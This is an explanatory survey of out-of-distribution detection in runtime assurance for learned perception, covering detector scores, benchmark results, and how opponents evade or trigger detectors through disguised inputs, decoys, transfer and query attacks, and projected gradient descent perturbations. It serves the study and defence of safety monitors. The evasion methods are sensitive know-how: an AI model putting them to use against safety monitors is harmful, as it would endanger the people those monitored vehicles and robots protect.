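# Out-of-distribution detection for learned perception under deliberate adversarial manipulation

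## What does an out-of-distribution detector do in a runtime assurance system?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while a machine-learning system is running, that an input differs in kind from the system's training data. The system is usually a neural network that classifies or measures something in a camera image. Such a network gives an answer for every image, and when the image shows objects or scenes absent from the training data, the answer is often wrong but given with high confidence. An OOD detector computes a score for how familiar the image looks and raises an alarm when the score falls too low. In vehicles, aircraft and robots, the alarm can take control away from the learned component before a perception error causes a collision.

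Runtime assurance, the architecture that acts on such alarms, is older than the deep networks it now surrounds. It pairs a capable but unverified component with a simpler, verified one, and a monitor switches between them. Most versions descend from the Simplex architecture, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) attributes to Seto and colleagues and to Sha. *GURU* (2026) traces it from Sha's 2001 work to flight control and spacecraft autonomy. Runtime assurance is attractive for learned components because of what *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls separation. The safety argument applies to the gate, so a team can retrain or replace the component behind it without redoing the argument.

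### From camera to fallback

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes a system that steers a taxiing aircraft. Cameras on the wings photograph the runway. A neural network acts as a learned sensor, estimating from each image the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading error in degrees. As in an ordinary control loop, a proportional controller converts these estimates into steering commands.

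Runtime assurance adds a monitor, a switch and a fallback. The monitor runs alongside the network, typically once or ten times a second, and reads the system's signals, the network's outputs and any trustworthy outside data, such as pilot input or a redundant sensor. The switch normally passes the network's estimates to the controller. When the monitor finds a violation, the switch disconnects the network and connects the fallback. The fallback may be as simple as dead reckoning, or it may be a routine that stops the aircraft and calls a remote operator.

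In this example the fallback replaces only the perception component. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) instead treat perception, planning and low-level control as one unverified controller. Their fallback is a verified controller that takes over the whole vehicle, for instance by emergency braking, hovering or driving at restricted speed. It performs less well, but engineers can analyse its behaviour. They also allow a milder intervention, called shielding, which rejects or modifies a single unsafe action and leaves the learned controller in control.

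Many of the checks a monitor can run are on outputs. He and colleagues give the examples of a range limit on the estimated distance from the centre line and an alarm when a large heading error persists for more than ten seconds. These checks catch impossible values and slow drifts, but not a plausible estimate that is wrong. An estimate of two metres passes every range check even if the true distance is twelve. An OOD detector catches some of these errors because it examines the input. For example, one of the failures that He and colleagues study is dirt or an insect on the camera lens, which is visible in the image whether or not the estimate looks reasonable.

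### The premise: errors come with unfamiliar inputs

A novelty detector measures how unusual an input is, whereas a safety engineer wants to know whether the perception output is wrong. Novelty is a reliable sign of error only if perception errs mainly on inputs that look unfamiliar and is mostly right on the rest. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) starts from this premise and illustrates it with a simulation in which a network estimated the distance to a stopped car ahead from camera images. The network was trained on scenes with little or no rain, where its average error was about half a metre. In one test run the rain grew heavier than anything in the training data, the error rose to almost nine metres, and the moving car hit the stopped one.

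Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which a system has safety approval, from the smaller region that the model has learned. In their example of a traffic-sign reader for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training images hardly cover it. The model may also have failed to learn some signs that the training data do cover, because of how its developers set up the training. Novelty is a reasonable clue in the first two cases. In the third, the image may not be novel, so a detector that compares it with the training data would have no basis for raising an alarm.

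Conversely, an unfamiliar input may do no harm. Cai and Koutsoukos found that the distance error stayed very small while the rain was only slightly heavier than in training. They therefore weighted each pixel by its influence on the network's output, so that unusual content in irrelevant parts of the image counts for less. The weighted detectors raised alarms a little later, which better matched the growth of the actual error.

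### Score, threshold and the measures of performance

Formally, an OOD detector is a function S and a threshold τ. It accepts an input x as familiar if S(x) ≥ τ and raises an alarm if S(x) < τ. Write P for the distribution of familiar inputs, those of the kind in the training data, and Q for some source of unfamiliar ones. Two rates then describe the detector:

α = Pr[S(x) < τ] when x comes from P (the false alarm rate)

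β = Pr[S(x) < τ] when x comes from Q (the detection rate)

The miss rate is 1 − β. Raising the threshold τ increases both α and β, so it reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

Engineers can estimate α before deployment from recordings of familiar conditions, and conformal methods can bound it under their own assumptions. The detection rate is harder to estimate because it depends on Q, and nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. Each published β therefore describes only one particular collection of unfamiliar inputs. Zheng and colleagues similarly point out that calibrating the threshold τ on test data gives empirical evidence about where a system fails, but no formal guarantee.

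Benchmarks mostly report two summary measures, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 (FPR stands for "false positive rate") is the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, or 1 − β when α is 5%. The name can confuse safety engineers because the literature treats a familiar verdict as positive, so a missed unfamiliar input counts as a false positive. Lower is better, and a detector that scored inputs at random would have an FPR95 of 95%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Chance is 50%. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, which makes it convenient for ranking detectors but less informative about a fielded system, which has to use a single threshold.

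A safety argument must also account for how long the detector takes to raise an alarm after an unfamiliar input arrives. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* cites work by Kaczmarek that uses a monitor's measured miss rate, false alarm rate and distribution of delays to bound the risk of failure over a given period. The bound applies to monitors whose errors are random and measurable.

### How detectors compute the score

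Most current detectors use values that the trained network already computes, without changing the network. For an image x, the last layer of a network that distinguishes K classes produces one number per class, the logits f₁(x) to f_K(x). The layer before it produces a longer list of numbers, the feature vector h(x), which summarises the image.

The oldest common baseline is the maximum softmax probability. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the score is the largest of them:

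S(x) = maxₖ exp fₖ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

The idea is that the network should be less decided about an object that belongs to none of its classes. A weakness is that the softmax keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 0.9995, and so do logits of 5, −3 and −4, although the network's response in the second case is much weaker overall. The energy score preserves this information. Leaving aside a scaling constant, it is

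S(x) = log Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

and it comes to about 10 for the first set of logits and about 5 for the second.

Another family measures distance in feature space. The Mahalanobis score uses the average feature vector μₖ of each class in the training data and a covariance matrix C, which records how widely the features normally spread in each direction:

S(x) = −minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

An input scores low if its features lie far from every class average, with distance counting for more in directions where familiar inputs vary little. A nearest-neighbour score is instead the negated sum of the distances d₁ to dₘ from the input to its m closest training examples, S(x) = −(d₁ + … + dₘ). How fast it can be computed depends on the space in which the distances are measured. When Cai and Koutsoukos measured them between whole images, comparing an image with 8,160 training images took about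 two seconds, while the camera delivered a new frame every 50 milliseconds.

Reconstruction scores need a separate network. An autoencoder compresses the image and rebuilds it as x̂, and because it has practised only on familiar images it should rebuild those best:

S(x) = −‖x − x̂‖²

In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos also describes a closely related method that trains a network φ to map familiar images close to a fixed centre c and uses S(x) = −‖φ(x) − c‖².

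Density models have failed in practice, although they look like the most principled option. They learn a probability density p over images and score each image x as S(x) = log p(x). In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained such models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the training photographs.

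Geometry explains part of this. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours is a point in 3,072 dimensions. A standard bell-shaped distribution in that many dimensions is densest at the centre, yet almost every sample lies about 55 units away from it, because there is far more volume further out. A smooth, low-contrast picture can sit near the centre, where the density is high but there are no real training images. The house numbers had a similar average brightness to the CIFAR-10 images and varied less around it. A high likelihood is therefore poor evidence that an image resembles the training data, even when nobody has designed the image to deceive.

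### False alarms at video rate

FPR95 is conventionally measured at a false alarm rate of 5%. At ten frames a second, that rate produces one false alarm every two seconds on average, so a vehicle that handed control to its fallback each time would hardly move.

An obvious way to reduce false interventions is to wait for several alarms in a row. If frames were independent, five consecutive familiar frames would all trigger alarms with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. At ten frames a second, that is roughly one false intervention in 89 hours. The rule requires half a second of observation, and it also misses more unfamiliar inputs. A detector that flags 80% of unfamiliar frames would flag five in a row only 33% of the time, again assuming independence.

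But video frames are not independent. A road sign or a patch of glare that lowers the score in one frame is still there in the next. In a driving simulation that also ran at ten frames a second, Cai and Koutsoukos found that the correlation between scores dropped below 0.1 only when frames were more than seven apart. Five adjacent frames are thus closer to one observation than to five. In the extreme case, where the score stays the same for a full second and then changes, the five-in-a-row rule removes no false episodes, and one occurs about every 20 seconds. The true interval is between 20 seconds and 89 hours, and only recordings from the intended environment can narrow that range.

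Practical systems use somewhat more refined rules. One detector in the same study keeps a running total of evidence that its inputs are novel. At each frame, it adds the new evidence and subtracts a fixed amount, but never lets the total fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, so either strong evidence over a few frames or weak evidence over many can trigger one. Cai and Koutsoukos credit the running total with nearly eliminating that detector's false alarms. However, the running total does not make correlated frames independent, and a longer memory still delays the alarm.

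### Performance when nobody is trying to fool the detector

Researchers usually sort unfamiliar images into near novelty, such as an animal species that resembles one of the known classes, and far novelty, such as a close-up of a fabric. The standard set of familiar images for large-scale tests is ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong recent classifier, and reported the best of the 21 results for each collection of unfamiliar images.

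| Unfamiliar images | Kind of novelty | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | far | 1.2 | 99.8 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 5.8 | 98.8 |
| Textures | far | 21.2 | 94.1 |
| NINCO | near | 16.9 | 96.7 |
| SSB-hard | near | 33.1 | 92.7 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | near | 65.0 | 84.2 |

The last row is the collection that Rozumnyi and colleagues assembled themselves, 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set in which experts later found none of the 1,000 classes. One image of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, had been labelled "electric ray". Because human labellers had already mislabelled these images, they are an unusually hard test, but they show how far performance falls as unfamiliar objects come to resemble familiar ones. The two measures disagree on another collection, IN1k-OOD, where the best AUROC was 83.3%, slightly worse than on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but the best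 FPR95 was 48.2%, considerably better.

Even the good rows somewhat overstate how well the detectors would do in practice, because the best of 21 was chosen after the results were known. An engineer has to choose beforehand, without knowing which kind of novelty will occur, and a weaker network or a poorly matched score makes a large difference. For far novelty on ResNet-50, an older and very common image network, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports average miss rates of 38.4% for the energy score, 51.5% for maximum softmax probability and 62.9% for Mahalanobis distance. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, by contrast, refined versions of the Mahalanobis score were the best choice for six of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried. Far novelty is also not always easier to detect than near novelty. With the softmax score on CIFAR-100,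 a set of small images in 100 classes, *AOE* (2026) reports a miss rate of 54.8% for near novelty and 58.7% for far.

Detectors built on vision-language models, which match images against text, can compare an image with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of names for things outside them. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a miss rate of 18.2% for such a detector on Textures and 60.9% on NINCO. Performance depends heavily on the list of outside names. Rozumnyi and colleagues used a language model to generate names of close relatives for every familiar class, which lowered the best miss rate on their collection to about 51%. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects in advance, it fell to 6.0%. The model had enough visual information to separate the images, but the detector needed the right names in advance.

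*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. No detector was best on every version. The pairing of detector and training method accounted for about 21% of all variation in AUROC, more than either factor did alone. Some modern training methods made the classifier more accurate but OOD detection slightly worse. These results undercut the promise of runtime assurance that engineers can retrain the learned component without revising the safety argument. A detector that uses the network's internal values changes whenever the network does, so engineers need to measure its α and β again.

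In the same experiments, the choice of score affected how much a detector revealed about errors on familiar images. The softmax score separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 90.7% when the network had classified the familiar images correctly, but only 67.7% when it had misclassified them. The score partly measures the network's uncertainty, so it often flags familiar images that the network misclassifies. Among familiar images alone, it separated correct classifications from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 84.8%. GRAM, a score that uses statistics from many layers of the network, reached about 89.7% against unfamiliar images in both cases, but it separated correct classifications from incorrect ones at 50.0%, which is exactly chance. GRAM is arguably the purer novelty detector, but the absence of a GRAM flag gives no information about whether the network has classified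 a familiar image correctly. The softmax score's sensitivity to uncertainty therefore has some value in a system that needs to catch errors.

### Tests on vehicles and robots

Image benchmarks test detectors on single pictures. The emergency-braking simulation of Cai and Koutsoukos is closer to the real task. In it, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away while the rain gradually increases. Their detectors raised zero to two false alarms, depending on the settings, across 108 episodes with rain inside the training range, and they missed none of the 92 episodes with rain beyond it. The paper's text gives an average detection delay of under 20 frames, but its table shows 12 to 24 frames, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds at 20 frames a second. A car at 97 km/h travels 27 metres in a second. Some of that distance is harmless, because perception errors are still small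 when the rain has just exceeded the training range.

These excellent results are partly due to the set-up. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings that gave few false alarms and an average delay below 25 frames. When they tuned for zero false alarms instead, the detectors missed up to two of the 92 episodes. They also tested only one kind of novelty, which affects the whole image and builds up over many frames. A test on real recordings from a Ford research vehicle had similarly good results, with no false alarms in 50 familiar episodes and at most one miss in 50 unfamiliar ones. The training data came from motorway driving under cloud and the unfamiliar data from residential streets in sunshine, so the change again affected the whole image.

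Small unfamiliar objects are harder to detect. Koutsoukos reports a test on airport images from Boeing in which the training data contained aeroplanes and ground vehicles, and people were the unknown class. The AUROC was about 85%, which means that in roughly one comparison out of seven, an image from the unknown class scored as at least as familiar as one from the known classes. In *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) ran a detector on the onboard computer of a Duckiebot, a small educational robot car, and used it to trigger emergency stops on a braking track they had designed. The stops succeeded 87.5% of the time.

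## What changes when an opponent chooses the input?

Natural novelty does not depend on the detector. In Cai and Koutsoukos's simulation, for example, the rain grew heavier whether or not the detector could recognise it. A detector that catches most natural novelty therefore makes the system safer on average. But an opponent can study the detector and look for inputs it misses, so safety then depends on the worst input the opponent can produce.

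*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a learned component intended for use in Germany. If half of all uses outside the intended conditions occur in other countries, and a location check recognises 99% of those, the check detects 49.5% of all out-of-scope use. This figure holds only while the mix of cases stays the same. An opponent who knows about the check can stay in Germany and violate some other condition, and the check will catch none of these attempts.

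Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, express the difference mathematically. For natural novelty, the miss rate 1 − β is simply Pr[S(x) ≥ τ] for images x from Q. Now let an opponent add to each image a change δ from a set Ω(x) of changes that leave its meaning intact. The miss rate becomes

Pr[max S(x + δ) ≥ τ] when x comes from Q, with the maximum taken over all δ in Ω(x)

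The false alarm rate changes in the same way, except that the opponent looks for the lowest score a familiar image can reach. In experiments, Ω(x) usually contains every change of at most ε per pixel. Researchers can't try them all, so they run a search, and the error they find is only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

In this formula, x is still drawn at random. An opponent who also chooses the image needs only one that passes. A detector that misses one unfamiliar image in 10,000 would do extremely well on any benchmark, but an opponent who tries 50,000 such images should expect about five to pass. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) found that simple changes of colour and geometry were enough to fool strong detectors for house numbers and celebrity faces.

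### The precedent of mimicry attacks

The same problem arose in computer security with intrusion detectors, which look for signs that an attacker has taken over a program. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, analysed a detector called pH, which recorded a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file). Like an OOD detector, pH needed only examples of normal behaviour. It learned which short sequences of calls occur in normal operation and reacted to unfamiliar ones. It detected the unmodified attack that Wagner and Soto tested.

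Wagner and Soto then searched for a version of the attack that pH would accept. They described the set of call sequences that pH treated as normal and the set that would do the intended damage, including versions padded with calls that have no effect. Any sequence in both sets is a mimicry attack. The first search found none, because the attack needed calls that never occurred in normal operation. They settled for a different kind of damage that did not need those calls, and the search then found a sequence with a few harmful calls among more than a hundred harmless ones. Every run of calls in it matched the database, so pH would not have raised an alarm at any threshold.

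The detector forced the attacker to change plans but did not prevent serious harm. Wagner and Soto acknowledge that they checked the sequence against the learned database without building a working attack, and that they studied only one attack on one program. They thought this showed that a risk existed, but not how large it was.

### Four routes to a wrong action

An opponent can attack a learned perception system in four ways. Only one, disguising something unfamiliar, starts from an input that an OOD detector is designed to catch.

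Chen and colleagues illustrate disguise with a mailbox. A traffic-sign reader has no class for mailboxes, so its detector should reject the image. The opponent changes the pixels slightly so that the detector accepts the image, and the classifier, which has to choose one of its known classes, labels it a stop sign. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) shows how much such changes can raise a classifier's confidence. A classifier trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 0.53 on the paper's examples of unfamiliar images. After the images were altered, it classified them as cats with an average confidence of 1.00.

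An opponent can also alter a familiar object so that the perception system misreads it but still gives it a high familiarity score. The best-known example is a traffic sign with stickers on it, which Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri include among physical attacks on autonomous systems in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*. Researchers disagree about whether such inputs count as familiar. Many papers on OOD detection treat attacked images as novel. Chen and colleagues conclude from their experiments that images with small perturbations aimed at the classifier should count as familiar. A stop sign with a few altered pixels is still a stop sign, so a detector is correct to accept it as familiar.

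OOD detectors were not designed to catch decoys, since nothing about the appearance of a good decoy is new. A decoy can be an unaltered object, such as a genuine stop sign that someone bolts to a post beside a motorway. The network correctly identifies the stop sign, but traffic should not stop there. A convincing inflatable lorry works similarly, except that the label "lorry" is also wrong. Wagner and Soto found the same kind of weakness in intrusion detectors. Most ignored the details of a system call, so opening a harmless library file looked the same as opening the password file.

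Finally, the opponent may want to trigger a false alarm. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a small change makes the detector reject a real stop sign, and the system discards the image without acting on it. In a runtime assurance system, the same false alarm would switch control to the fallback. If repeated often enough, such alarms could keep a vehicle stationary or in its least capable mode, even though perception had made no mistake. Chen and colleagues noted that earlier work on robust detection had concentrated on novel inputs disguised as familiar ones and paid little attention to false alarms.

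### Novelty and error are different properties

These routes exist because an input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and perceived correctly or incorrectly, in any combination.

| | Perceived correctly | Perceived incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Normal operation; any alarm is a false alarm | An error that even a perfect novelty detector accepts |
| Unfamiliar input | The network copes; the alarm is unnecessary | The error that the detector exists to catch |

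The stickered sign belongs in the top right cell of the table and the mailbox in the bottom right. An induced alarm starts in the top left, as does the misplaced stop sign, because the table shows only whether the network has recognised the object, not whether the object can be trusted.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should be judged by the columns of this table, not its rows. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it gets right, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) now stands for the true answer, and they call any input outside that set "out of model scope". They point out that the boundary of the familiar region is hard to draw. When they brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. These figures don't show at which step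 the images became unfamiliar, but each answer was clearly right or wrong.

The main experiment measured how much a perfect novelty detector would help. The researchers paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar ones and used two network designs, which gave 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar collections covered new classes, changed image quality and adversarial attacks. Because the researchers knew the source of every image, they could simulate a detector that never confused familiar with unfamiliar. With new classes, this ideal detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It did worse with changed image quality and attacks. The errors it missed were ordinary mistakes on familiar images.

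The share of errors that a novelty detector catches depends on the mix of images, and a test set contains far more unfamiliar images than most journeys do. Suppose that one input in a hundred is unfamiliar and always misread, and that the network also misreads 5% of familiar inputs. In 10,000 inputs, it makes 100 errors on unfamiliar inputs and 495 on familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector catches 100 of these 595 errors, or about 17%. This calculation ignores the similarity between consecutive video frames and the fact that some errors have worse consequences than others, but the experiment by Guérin and colleagues may well understate the problem for a system that rarely encounters unfamiliar inputs.

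They also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they counted detected errors or detected novelty. Outside-the-Box, for example, was clearly the most cautious only when they counted errors. A monitor chosen using a novelty benchmark can therefore be the wrong one for detecting errors. Later work on monitoring for aircraft landing makes a similar argument, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors.

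A second criticism, made by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, is that common detectors measure indecision between known classes or distance in feature space, rather than whether an input comes from a different source. A classifier that has only learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane shares the features that distinguish the two.

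In one demonstration, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. It had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Uncertainty scores failed for a different reason. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network can reasonably be uncertain about their labels. Uncertainty scores barely separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of around 60%. Across 14 networks and several collections of unfamiliar images, the average FPR95 of the logit-based scores exceeded 60%.

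Li and colleagues tested whether a better score could fix this by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although no real detector has the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with this help, and with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error was over 5% on a difficult collection. They call this error irreducible, but strictly it is a limit for linear classifiers. A more flexible classifier might do better, though it would also need examples of the unfamiliar images in advance.

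The usual remedies have the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unfamiliar" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a network to be uncertain about a broad collection of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks that involved new classes, but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten percentage points.

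Despite both criticisms, novelty remains useful as a warning of natural failures. When an object belongs to none of the known classes, any label the network gives it is wrong, so every correct novelty alarm catches an error. Bad weather can also raise novelty and error together, as in the braking simulation. Li and colleagues themselves report that extensive pre-training on many classes generally improves detection. A running system also has no access to the true answer, so it has to rely on a proxy for error. Guérin and colleagues accept this and propose keeping the existing detectors but evaluating them by how well they detect the network's errors.

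However, the reply holds only if novelty and error have common causes. Rain affects both, but an opponent can change one without changing the other. Features that the classifier had no reason to learn are particularly useful for this, because changing them affects neither the logits nor the distance score.

### What the opponent may know

How well an opponent can exploit such gaps depends partly on access to the network. An opponent with full access, usually called white-box, has the network's structure and parameters and can calculate which pixel changes raise the score fastest. Sehwag and colleagues mainly assumed this access so that their results would not depend on keeping a defence secret. Wagner and Soto had reasoned similarly that a widely deployed detector will eventually leak.

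An opponent who doesn't have the target model can plan an attack using a substitute, a different model that performs a similar task. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the pure form of this attack as one in which the opponent has full access to the substitute and sends no queries to the target. The attack's success depends on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another.

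An opponent with query access can submit inputs to the target and observe the results. These may be full class probabilities, as with the commercial content-moderation service that Sehwag and colleagues attacked, or only an alarm or its absence. In *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020), an attack that used class scores and substitutes trained on unrelated images made an ImageNet classifier err every time, after 491 queries on average. Forcing one particular wrong class took 6,925 queries on average and succeeded in 94.7% of cases. The opponent can also use queries to train a better substitute, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) notes that the opponent can choose them to locate the target's decision boundary. A vehicle on the road reveals much less, since an observer sees at most that it has braked or slowed down.

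Capturing equipment removes much of this protection. An opponent who recovers the parameters from one unit knows those of every other unit with the same software. If the parameters stay encrypted, the opponent can still feed images to the captured unit for as long as it runs. Access to a machine similar to the target may be enough. Wagner and Soto argued that an attacker could approximate a machine's record of normal behaviour by examining several others of the same type, although they did not test how accurate the approximation would be.

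Knowing more about a detector does not always make an opponent dramatically more successful. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) tested a detector of adversarial images against two opponents with full access to the classifier. An opponent who learned only whether the detector had raised an alarm got 6.8% of the previously detected attacks past it. An opponent who also knew which features the detector used got 14% past it. These figures cover only two particular attacks, and a better one could succeed more often.

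### How well attacks transfer

The most systematic measurements come from deepfake detectors, which classify images of faces as real or manipulated. These are not OOD detectors, but an opponent similarly wants to get an image past a learned filter. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pre-training and five sets of training data. Against each detector, they used two attack methods to alter 2,000 manipulated images, changing no pixel by more than 8/255, and then tested the altered images on all the other detectors.

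On average, 7.2% of the images transferred with the first method and 19.5% with the second, which builds changes that survive small rotations, shifts and noise. Images transferred more often between similar models. With the first method, an identical network design raised success by 22 percentage points. With the second, the largest gains came from shared pre-training (21 points) and shared training data (19 points). Keeping the network design secret therefore gives little protection if the opponent can guess which public data the developers used.

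Mamede and colleagues also calculated how often at least one altered version of an image would pass, after excluding every substitute that had the target's network design or its complete set of manipulated training images. The rate rose to 64.5%. This figure assumes that the opponent has 60 or 80 altered versions of each image and uses one that passes whenever one exists. The averages better describe a single blind attempt. An opponent with many attempts, or with a few queries to sort the candidates, comes closer to the higher figure.

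The best substitute depends partly on whether the target is hardened, so it helps the opponent to know this. Against a strongly hardened image classifier, *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that one attack succeeded in 0.53% of cases with an ordinary substitute and 8.16% with a hardened one. Against an ordinary classifier, hardened substitutes did worse than ordinary ones by 35 percentage points on average. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 hardened models and found that a substitute's own robustness did not predict how well its attacks transferred. Transfer between two models can also work better in one direction than the other. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), attacks built on a vision transformer, a newer network design, fooled an older convolutional network much more often than the reverse.

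There is less evidence on OOD detectors themselves, and most of it comes from developers testing their own hardened designs. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that its detector, ATD, withstood attacks built on other detectors. *HALO* (2025) tested its own detector and ATD on images made to attack the other, and also tried an attack that needs no access to the network's internal calculations. Both kinds of attack were only somewhat less effective than attacks with full access, so keeping these detectors secret would add little to whatever robustness they have.

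## How easily can a digital perturbation make an unfamiliar image look familiar?

A digital perturbation alters the stored pixel values of an image after the camera has taken it. The opponent looks for the change δ that gives an unfamiliar image x the highest possible score within the budget ε:

maximise S(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

An opponent who wants a false alarm starts with a familiar image and alters it to minimise the detector's familiarity score. Experiments on these attacks often use a limit of ε = 8/255, so each pixel value can change by at most about 3% of the full brightness range and the altered image looks almost the same to a person.

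The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient of S, which lists how quickly the score rises as each pixel value increases. An opponent with full access can calculate this gradient. At each step, the opponent moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the score, then resets any value more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value. The gradient changes as the image changes, so the opponent recalculates it and repeats, typically for tens of steps. A one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, is quicker but weaker.

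### Why many small changes add up

Consider a detector with a linear score, S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. The opponent's best move is to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then adds to the score, and the total gain is

ε (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × n × (average magnitude of the weights)

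A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. If the average weight magnitude is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the gain is about 0.96. Suppose that familiar images typically score 0.8 higher than unfamiliar ones. The perturbation more than closes the gap, and a budget of about 6.6/255 would have been enough. (The calculation ignores values that are already at 0 or 1 and can move only one way.)

Each pixel value contributes only about 0.0003, but the total is large because there are thousands of contributions and the opponent has given them all the same sign. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because most of the contributions cancel. If every value moved up or down by 8/255 at random, and every weight had a magnitude of exactly 0.01, the score would typically shift by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less than the opponent's change causes. A detector can therefore be very stable under ordinary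 camera noise and still be easy to push in one particular direction.

Over such a small range of pixel values, a neural network's nonlinear score is often close enough to linear for the same effect to appear. Recalculating the gradient at each step helps correct for the curvature.

### Undefended detectors under attack

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, ran this attack on a range of unprotected scores as a baseline for their own defence. They used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, trained on CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over three training runs. The unfamiliar images came from six collections, including other everyday objects, handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The attack had full access to the network and took 40 gradient steps on the score itself. One version lowered only the scores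 of familiar images, and the other raised only the scores of unfamiliar images.

Besides the softmax and energy scores, the comparison includes GEN, which measures how widely the softmax probabilities spread over the classes, and fDBD, which estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundary with another class. ODIN slightly alters each image to raise the model's confidence before computing the softmax score, because confidence usually rises more for familiar images. PRO instead alters each image to lower its score, which usually falls more for unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

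| Score | Familiar lowered, 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Unfamiliar raised, 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 68.4 | 48.7 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| Energy | 72.3 | 51.2 | 20.8 | 55.2 | 22.9 | 3.2 |
| GEN | 72.0 | 52.4 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 24.1 | 3.5 |
| ODIN | 69.1 | 50.4 | 24.8 | 52.6 | 25.9 | 5.6 |
| fDBD | 76.2 | 58.9 | 35.5 | 69.5 | 43.5 | 17.9 |
| PRO with GEN | 81.8 | 71.9 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 41.3 | 10.5 |

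A lightly smoothed version of GEN reached 91% on the same collections without an attack, so the unsmoothed scores presumably started at a similar level.

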